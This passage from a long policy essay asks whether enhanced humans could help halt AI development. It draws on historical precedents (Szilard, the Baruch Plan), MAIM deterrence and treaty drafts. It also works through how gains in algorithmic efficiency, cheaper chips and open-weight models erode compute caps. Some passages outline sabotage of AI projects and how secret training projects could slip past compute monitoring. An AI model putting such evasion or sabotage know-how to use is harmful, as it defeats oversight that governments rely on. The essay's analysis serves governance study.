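An enhanced person might instead get rich from an invention. A preliminary paper, Terviö (2023), *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, cites Finnish research in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a spatial reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. Researchers disagree about whether the very rich are unusually clever. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish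 men and found that average ability stopped rising above an income of €60,000 a year. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. In Terviö's similar Finnish data, ability keeps rising with income right to the top. But even there, men in the top 1 percent for ability were among the top 1 percent of wage earners in only about 11 percent of the years between ages 35 and 45.

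Even a huge fortune might not be enough to halt AI by buying up the chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year would cost about $625 billion, and manufacturers would make more. The money would probably be more effective if spent on lobbyists, election campaigns and inspectors' equipment.

Leading a popular movement takes less money and can pressure several governments at once. But it takes years, and a great many people have to trust the leader enough to give up their time or risk their jobs.

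Unlike these other routes, a secret technical advantage might not depend on other people's consent. Someone who could break into any computer in the world could ruin training runs. But they would have to stay ahead of the companies' defenders, who would have help from AI and perhaps from enhanced colleagues, and each attack might reveal how it worked. Governments could also mistake the damage for an attack by a rival country. This route is the most natural one for a lone genius and has the fewest safeguards if the genius is wrong.

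### Intelligence and leadership

Voters and followers respond to how a leader seems, and a leader may seem too clever. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and had intelligence scores for 171 of them. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how often each manager did things that people associate with good leadership, such as setting a strategy or inspiring the staff. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell, with a clear decline at 128.

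The researchers were testing a theory that Simonton had published in 1985. It assumes that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and that anybody more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. A leader's influence is then

influence = share of the group who can follow − share who can criticise

If a leader is of average intelligence for the group, 34 percent of the group can follow them and 50 percent can criticise them, so the leader's influence, the first figure minus the second, is negative. Influence peaks at 19 points when the leader is 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, where 31 percent can follow and 12 percent can criticise. At two standard deviations, hardly anyone can criticise the leader, but only 14 percent can follow. The best leader should therefore be about 18 IQ points above the group's average.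 The researchers estimated the average employee's IQ in these companies at about 106, which gives a predicted peak of 124, close to the peak they found.

By this formula, only about one person in a billion, or roughly eight people in the world, could follow someone with an IQ of 205, the level tsvibt wants to reach. That is absurd, because clever people can simplify what they say. The theory assumes they won't, because simplifying looks condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others, but plenty of physicists have written popular books without coming across as either.

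The evidence for the decline is also thin. The managers' average IQ was 111, and if their scores followed the usual bell curve, only about ten of the 171 were above 130. Antonakis and colleagues stress that they measured how people saw the managers, not what the managers achieved. They note that historians' ratings of American presidents have a correlation of 0.55 with the presidents' estimated intelligence, but that the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins. So an enhanced person might govern well but struggle to get elected. Getting elected would probably be easier in a population with people at every level of intelligence in between, since some of them could explain the cleverest people's ideas to everybody else.

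### Szilard and the fission secret

Szilard also tried to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, based on letters and interviews). In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their most dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then. Because he had taken out patents, they also suspected he was after money.

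In January 1939 Szilard, now in New York, heard that German scientists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and replied "Nuts!" By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found about two neutrons per split, which made a chain reaction look just possible. Fermi agreed to delay publication because he was willing to go along with a majority.

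Szilard and a few other refugees then persuaded prominent British physicists, a rival laboratory in Washington and the editor of America's main physics journal. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but agreed to help. Under the plan, scientists would still send their papers to journals straight away, so they would get credit when the papers were safe to print.

The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had nearly the same results, refused to join and decided to publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official history, attributed the refusal to a single American letter that had already gone to a journal. Weart found several more reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He expected somebody to break the agreement, and his team might then have lost the credit and the money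 for developing nuclear power. As far as the French knew, the plan also came from only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. On 22 April 1939, Joliot's team published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, soon alerted their governments.

Szilard had more success in 1940, after Fermi discovered that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague persuaded him. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit used a new position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him every paper on fission. Within a few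 weeks the committee controlled all publication on fission in America. German troops were overrunning France, and few scientists objected.

Szilard saw the danger years before almost anybody else, but for most of that time his foresight did him little good. Persuading colleagues one by one to withhold their results wasn't enough, because a single refusal could ruin the plan. Censorship worked once people were frightened and somebody with an official position controlled the few journals that mattered. Even then, it slowed the Germans but didn't halt the research, and the Americans went on to build the bomb.

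### The Baruch Plan and preventive war

In 1945 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. Scientists warned that its monopoly wouldn't last, and in June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from the uranium mines onward, and would inspect every country. The Security Council could punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

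Many of the plan's technical ideas came from a committee that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. But even the cleverest part of the design did not resolve which country would act first. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before it accepted inspections, and it refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually win a vote. Ten countries voted for the plan at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

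Some people wanted to use force instead. The best known was John von Neumann, the mathematician whose ability Yudkowsky and Soares use as a measure of how clever enhanced researchers should be. He had worked on the atomic bomb and helped to found game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation. According to The Guardian Weekly's *Number cruncher*, he thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes his most famous remark: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" An essay on the history site Bunk points out that he enjoyed provoking people and may have said it for effect. But generals, members of Congress and the philosopher Bertrand Russell made similar arguments, so the idea had serious support.

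America still did not launch a preventive war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended in a report to President Truman that America prepare to strike before an enemy could attack. They marked the crucial paragraphs for his attention and left the decision to him. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." *Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that the most important reason America never used its nuclear monopoly to attack was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

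Time's 1950 article *Background For War* also argued that an attack would be a terrible military mistake. It guessed that the Soviet Union already had between 10 and 60 bombs, which American aircraft had little hope of finding. The Soviet army could also occupy Western Europe while the two sides bombed each other.

Von Neumann correctly predicted that the American nuclear monopoly would end and that the arms race would be dangerous. Blair (1957), in *Passing of a Great Mind*, credited him with helping to put the West in an "immeasurably stronger position" in that race. The US government valued his help with building weapons, but wouldn't start a war because he argued for one. So far it has been right not to, since more than 75 years have passed without the nuclear war he thought inevitable, though perhaps that was luck. If von Neumann had been able to act alone, he might have killed millions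 of people to prevent a war that hasn't happened.

### Ways to stop a known project

If a government wants a halt, ordinary law should be enough to impose one within its own country. A company needs staff, buildings, electricity and a bank account, and a court can take any of these away. To stop a project, a law would have to let a judge close it, and present laws are much weaker. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that from January 2027 New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

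A government that refuses to join a halt is a much harder problem. Other countries would probably start by refusing to sell it chips. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips. Export limits work slowly because they don't affect the chips a country already has, and with enough of those it could finish a dangerous training run within weeks.

Countries could then add sanctions, such as bans on trade, travel and the use of foreign banks. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Sanctions are more likely to work on a government that wants AI for economic growth, which sanctions would reduce, than on one that believes AI will soon make it too powerful to punish.

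Sabotage is faster, but it usually only delays a project. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and carried on. AI projects have more weak points than centrifuges do, since an attacker might corrupt the training data, damage the cooling system or quietly introduce errors into the code. Enhanced people might be extremely good at this, but they would have to succeed again and again.

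The last resort is a military strike. Large data centres are easy to hit and slow to rebuild, but a strike can't destroy every copy of a model's weights or what the engineers know. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor from the air. Iraq then began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. A strike on a country with nuclear weapons could also start the kind of nuclear war that Truman refused to begin.

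*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was published online to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would make it lawful for members to use sabotage, seize chips or take military action if there were credible evidence that anybody was trying to build a superintelligent machine. Except in emergencies, a member would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules.

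That promise could prevent some wars, but a country outside the treaty won't have made it. The draft also lets one member decide that the evidence is good enough, and an executive council reviews the decision afterwards. In practice, only powerful countries could use this right, and nobody could safely use it against them. For the large programmes in the United States and China, agreement is therefore the only realistic method on the list.

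### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) think that threats could partly replace an agreement. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, a country about to get superintelligence could dominate every other country, so its rivals would sabotage or bomb the project first, and the threat of this would deter every country from trying.

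*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a form of deterrence between states already exists, because the largest training runs need data centres that nobody can hide and any one rival could attack. It recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing which projects count as threatening and using AI to help with inspections. It also recommends that countries keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and compete in ordinary uses of AI.

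In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the idea is worth preparing but doubts that it describes the world today. For the threat to deter a government, that government has to believe that superintelligence is close, that its rival believes this too, that the rival will attack, and that the attack will either succeed or lead to total war. Mowshowitz points out that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a nuclear bomb. A bomb test is easy to recognise, but governments could argue for months about whether a new model was dangerous. Sabotage may also get harder as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors. Mowshowitz also questions how much a delay of a few months would be worth.

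A rough calculation shows how convincing the threat would have to be. Suppose a government values finishing its project at 10 points and counts having a rival wreck it as a loss of 5. If p is the chance that the rival stops it, starting the project is worth 10(1 − p) − 5p on average, which is positive only if p is below two thirds. To stop the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to attack and succeed. If these steps are equally likely, each given the ones before it, each must be about 87 percent likely for p to reach two thirds.

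Enhanced people could improve the chances of noticing and sabotaging a project. They would find it much harder to convince a foreign government that their own president would risk a war. If they failed, the threat could make things worse because, as MIRI warns, a country that doubts it can stop its rival may decide to race as well. Even if the threat worked perfectly, it would discourage only the last step. Governments would still have good reason to get as close to superintelligence as they dared, so that they could finish quickly if the threat weakened.

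### A coalition without every country

MIRI proposes that a group of countries make it impractical for anyone else to build dangerous AI. The group would include the United States, China and the countries that make essential parts of AI chips, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Members would halt their own work on dangerous AI, stop selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders, and prevent outsiders from renting members' computers for forbidden work. Countries outside the group would have to rely on their existing chips, which wear out and become obsolete.

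To attract new members, the coalition would give poorer countries technical help and let countries that joined use its computers for safe purposes. It would restrict trade with countries that stayed out and refuse to import their AI services. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, much as Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. A researcher who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

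MIRI admits several problems. One careless project outside the coalition could cancel out everyone else's restraint. Watching outsiders would be most expensive at the start, when few members shared the cost, and small countries might wait for others to pay. Even a few leading researchers moving to a country outside the coalition could help its programme a lot. Companies there could also sell better AI more cheaply, and companies inside would then lobby their governments to leave. Better training methods could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, which is why MIRI wants to start soon.

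The argument is fairly convincing for small and medium-sized countries. Few of them have large numbers of chips, none could quickly learn to make its own, and most depend on trade with America or China. But the argument doesn't work for America or China themselves. If America stayed out, the coalition would lose the companies that design most AI chips and own most of the world's AI computing power. If China stayed out, America would probably refuse to stop, as the analysts in the Plan A scenario advise. So an enhanced person wouldn't have to persuade almost 200 governments, but would still have to persuade the two that would give up the most.

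### Where governments stand

At the end of 2026, neither the US nor China is offering a halt. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, to coordinate rules and spread the technology's benefits.

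On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

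None of these four things would stop anyone from building a more capable model. But disclosure and independent checks would help prepare for a halt, because governments can't limit work they don't know about. Burnham's warning describes the beginning of an intelligence explosion, so at least one head of government now publicly takes that possibility seriously. But Britain makes and owns few of the world's AI chips. Like Szilard in 1939, its government sees the problem but has to persuade the people who have the laboratories.

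Governments can change their minds quickly after a frightening event, as American physicists did in June 1940, when they accepted censorship that most of them would have rejected six months earlier. If a frightening event involving AI has a similar effect, it will matter a great deal whether somebody has a workable plan ready. A few very able people could write one without having any power beforehand.

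### The danger of a seizure of power

To halt AI everywhere, enhanced people would need to know where the world's chips were, enter any building that might contain them, and overcome any government that resisted. A group that could do all this could also prevent its opponents from organising, and might be able to rule permanently.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they expect the problem to be manageable if the enhanced people keep ordinary human emotions, are visibly altruistic to begin with, gain intelligence only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with the right incentives. The enhancement would also need to go only far enough for them to design a safe superintelligence without becoming one themselves.

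Ordinary human emotions aren't much of a safeguard by themselves, since dictators have had them too. The other conditions help more, but it's hard to test for altruism in a person who stands to gain by faking it, and very clever people would presumably be better at faking it. Raising intelligence slowly would give others time to notice a problem, but it would also lengthen the already long wait for enhanced people.

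The draft treaty shows that designing the institution is hard too. It would set up an international agency whose director-general could, in an emergency, immediately change the limits on training, chips and research for up to 30 days before the executive council had to approve. Dismissing the director-general would take a two-thirds majority of the council's 15 members, so an enhanced director-general who kept six of them loyal could not be dismissed during a four-year term, and could serve a second term if reappointed. These rules are normal for an international official, but they may not be strong enough for someone who can out-argue every member of the council.

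Governments could reduce the danger by letting enhanced people advise, judge research and work on alignment, while ordinary officials kept control of the inspectors and the armed forces. But those officials could then ignore the advice, as Truman rejected preventive war. This is a problem for anyone who expects enhanced people to impose the halt themselves, because those people would need enough power to overrule the governments meant to keep them in check. The problem is much smaller for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want ordinary governments to impose the halt first and would need enhanced people mainly in laboratories.

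## How the spread of computation weakens a halt

Suppose the United States and China agree to a halt and enforce a limit on training. The best argument that the halt would still fail is that the limit stays fixed while dangerous models become easier to train. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, chips get cheaper and reach more people, and companies publish models that anyone can copy. Eventually a dangerous project would need only the computers that a small business or hobbyist already owns, and inspectors would have to watch millions of ordinary machines to stop it. Law-abiding developers would have stopped long before then, so whoever built the dangerous AI would be someone who ignores the law.

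All three trends are real, but they move at different speeds, and a halt would slow some much more than others.

### The time until a cap stops working

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given level of capability needs. Let C be the training compute that a dangerous model would need today, and let g be the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After t years the same model needs only C/gᵗ. Somebody can train it without breaking the rules once this falls to the legal cap, which happens when

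t = ln(C/cap) / ln(g)

If C is 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the computation needed must fall by a factor of 100 to reach the cap. This takes 4.61/1.79, or about 2.6 years, with a sixfold gain each year, and about 4.2 years with a threefold gain. The table gives the number of years for other values, with the same cap.

| Yearly gain (g) | C = 10²⁵ | C = 10²⁶ | C = 10²⁷ |
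|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| 1.2 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 37.9 |

Nobody knows C for a model that could set off an intelligence explosion, but an error in C affects how long the cap lasts less than the yearly gain does. If such a model needs ten times as much compute as people think, the cap lasts 1.3 years longer at a sixfold yearly gain. Slowing the yearly gain from 6 to 1.2 adds more than twenty years.

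Governments could lower the cap each year to keep up, but at a sixfold annual gain, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ within five years. A single gaming card could do that much training in roughly two weeks, so the inspectors would again have to monitor ordinary computers.

### How fast methods are improving

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g by putting 179 models on one scale of capability. They used 1,324 scores from 38 tests, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then looked at three families of models from Meta. Models within a family differ in size but share the same methods, so they show what extra compute achieves by itself. Multiplying the compute by about 2.7 (the number e) added 0.168 points on average. Among the most capable models of each period, better methods added about 0.297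 points a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This number is very uncertain. Two of the families gave gains of 4 and 5 times a year, while the third gave 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. At 50 times a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would fit under MIRI's cap in just over a year, while at 1, which means no improvement, it never would. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. That figure may be more relevant to a halt, because somebody with few chips would want the most efficient methods.

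Individual models also show how much the need for compute can fall. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 126 on Epoch's capability index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, used a fifth as much and scored 146. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with perhaps eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. These comparisons probably exaggerate the improvement in methods, because developers can train on text written by other models, and the totals leave out the compute used to produce that text.

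The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, where Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a fellow founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute and that many recent gains came from better methods. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish also warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

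backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov also thinks it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered in 2026 are three times as efficient, an equally good model still needs 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next larger model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If that were the first dangerous one, MIRI's cap would hold for 4.1 years at a sixfold gain and 6.7 years at a threefold gain.

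Nesov is right that the disclosure doesn't ruin the agreements, but it shortens the protection they provide. At the rates above, a government that assumed C was 10²⁷ and then learned it was 10²⁶ would lose one to two years of protection.

### Whether the gains are speeding up

Efficiency might now be improving faster than when Ho and colleagues measured it. OpenAI has published its models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

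The newer models may have used more compute as well as better methods, so a sevenfold acceleration in log-perplexity doesn't mean that g is seven times higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March as two years of research producing results all at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power it had been unable to use before. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that anyone proposing another explanation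 has to show that it is better.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability, including Epoch AI's, don't show the same jump. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, which would affect the indexes but not the perplexity. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it says has had less review than its usual reports.

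If gw is right, efficiency has jumped once and will go back to growing at roughly its old rate. A single threefold jump shortens the life of a cap by one year when g is 3, and by about seven months when g is 6. A lasting rise in g would shorten it far more. Less than a year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which has happened, so anyone planning a halt should allow for both.

### Capable hardware in more hands

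Ordinary people can already run good models at home. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any size. Its latest comparison used Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI calculated that the card's memory could hold a model with about 40 billion parameters at around half a byte each. It fitted trend lines to the two groups' scores and measured the average distance between the lines.

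The home models were 7.4 months behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent in December 2024, and a model from LG that fits on the card scored 74 percent the following July. The lag was 7.3 months on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, 6.3 months on a combined index, and 12.4 months in a contest where people choose the better of two answers.

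Epoch AI warns that developers of small models may tune them for well-known tests, so the lag in everyday use could be longer. The calculation also assumes fairly short conversations, and models that reason at length need more memory. The data end in August 2025, before AI systems began working for long periods as agents, and the gap could be larger for that kind of work.

Training a leading model at home is still far from feasible. A graphics card like the RTX 5090 has very roughly a fifth of an H100's speed, so in practice it might perform 10¹⁴ training operations a second. At that rate, it would need about 320 years to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. About eighty such cards would equal the sixteen H100s that the draft treaty lets people keep undeclared.

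The fear that someone could build a superintelligence in a garage depends on the compute needed for training continuing to fall. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, then after 5.8 years a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be trained on one card in a year. With a threefold annual improvement, reaching that point would take 9.4 years. Both calculations assume that efficiency improves as quickly for tiny training runs as for enormous ones, and there is good evidence against that.

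Cheaper hardware adds less to the danger than better methods do. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the chips to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a year would cost roughly $200 million. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, that cost would fall to $1 million in 4.8 years. If chips also gave 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, it would take 3.9 years. A halt could largely prevent the savings from cheaper chips by controlling the factories, but researchers could still improve training methods without new chips.

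People could also combine chips in different places and train over the internet. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across several continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is a seventeenth of MIRI's cap and less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. A run seventeen times larger would not be surprising after two years of progress, so this kind of training could exceed a low cap well before it could match the largest data centres.

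### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models need no further training before people can use them. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

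The index combines many tests into one number, so it can hide weaknesses in particular skills. It also covers only models that outsiders can test. AI companies have stronger unreleased models, and the lag behind those must be longer.

A halt would ban the publication of dangerous new models, so the danger from open weights depends mostly on how capable the best published model is when the halt begins. If the leading closed models aren't dangerous by then, the published ones probably aren't either. If governments wait until a closed model frightens them, they may have only about four months before someone publishes a model as capable.

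Published models also give a violator a head start that the formula leaves out. Someone who wants a better version of Kimi K2.5 can start from the model Moonshot published, without repeating its 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. MIRI's lower cap on post-training is meant to limit this. A violator can also train a smaller model on a published model's answers. DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on answers from its much larger R1 model, and the result scored 62 percent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47 percent for another version of the 32-billion-parameter model without this training.

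An intelligence explosion would take a large amount of computing as well as a capable model. A gaming card might run one or a few copies of a model as good as a human researcher, while a company with a million chips could run a huge number and test their ideas in large experiments. Inspectors could therefore still control the computing needed to run all those copies, even if every hobbyist had the model on disk. This protection weakens as models need less computing to run or fewer experiments to make progress.

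### What a halt would do to research

The estimates of g come from a period when companies spent enormous sums on AI research. A halt would end most of that research, so g should fall. Scher guessed that 1 to 10 percent of the effort would continue. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would reduce a sixfold yearly gain to a factor of 6⁰·¹, or about 1.2. A model that needs 10²⁶ now would then take almost 26 years to fit under a cap of 10²⁴.

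But progress might not slow in proportion to the cut in research effort. The remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first and duplicate less of each other's work. If progress depended on the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort would still bring about 32 percent of the progress. Efficiency would then improve by a factor of about 1.8 each year, and the cap would last only eight years. If effort fell to 1 percent, the cap would again last almost 26 years. So a halt with well-enforced research restrictions could last several times as long as one with loosely enforced restrictions.

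AI researchers are the greatest threat to this part of the case for a halt. The formula treats g as constant, but in an intelligence explosion it would rise as the machines improved their own methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how economists' models handle this. They compare the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency with the growth rate of the work that goes into research:

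r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement in the AI researchers produces a larger one, and progress speeds up even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, and progress fades. A secret project with AI researchers and an r above 1 could overtake a cap far sooner than the table suggests, without extra human staff or newly manufactured chips.

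A halt also can't make anyone forget methods that already exist. McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, it has methods that they lack, and a leak could quickly make other projects more efficient without any new research. Other leading companies probably have such methods too.

Some proposals would spread such methods deliberately. In the Plan A scenario, as backslashN describes it, developers can publish advances in training because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded from Kaplan's figures that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that the pause therefore couldn't last as long. Sharing methods would make the remaining research easier to inspect, among other benefits, but a government that wanted a long halt would do better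 to keep the most efficient methods secret, as Szilard wanted to do with fission.

### Gains that need a large training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. They started from an estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they took a small modern model, replaced its parts one at a time with older versions, and measured how much extra compute it needed to perform equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

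They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute that notable models used in 2023, gave a 352-fold gain. Better balancing of a model's size against its training data also helped mostly at large scales.

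Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year, and attributed 88 percent of it (on a logarithmic scale) to these two changes. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over a decade might have been about 20 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the earlier paper behind the estimate of 22,000, had looked for this kind of effect in published results and judged it negligible.

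The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading models, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The experiments also left out improvements since 2023, including newer kinds of reinforcement learning. But the gap between the two designs widened as the researchers added compute, and the earlier paper's method could easily have missed this.

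Methods that pay off only in large training runs wouldn't help someone at home with one gaming card very much, so the 5.8 years calculated above is probably too short. These methods would still help a developer who obeyed MIRI's cap. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap is almost a hundred times larger than the training runs for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352-fold gain, so the developer would get nearly all the benefits they describe and miss only those that appear in even larger runs.

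In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the multiplier rises smoothly between the two, it is about 1.6 for a gaming card that runs for a year and 3.1 at MIRI's cap. A developer at the cap therefore gets most of the improvement, but the card's owner does not.

Davidson asks whether this effect would prevent an intelligence explosion in a company whose stock of chips stopped growing. He thinks it would make little difference, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In another of his hypothetical examples, new methods look about three times as efficient when a company tests them on a larger model and 2.5 times as efficient at the old size, so the correction is small. He calls on companies to publish the data that would settle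 the question.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a much stronger version, in which better methods stop improving a model once there isn't enough compute to use them. If AI worked like this, a cap on compute would also be a firm cap on capability. But DeepSeek-V3.2 far outperformed GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, which suggests that AI doesn't work like this, at least at present scales. The truth probably lies between this extreme and the simple formula. For example, if the compute needed falls sixfold a year from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP but only twofold a year from there to 10²⁴, the whole fall takes 4.6 years instead of the 2.6 given by the simple formula.

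Finding new methods may also require large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an excellent idea could look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. Researchers under a halt would then unknowingly discard some of the best ideas. This wouldn't stop every discovery, since many past advances needed only a handful of chips. But it is a good reason to expect a cap on compute to lower g even if nobody enforced the rules on research.

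### Chips that wear out

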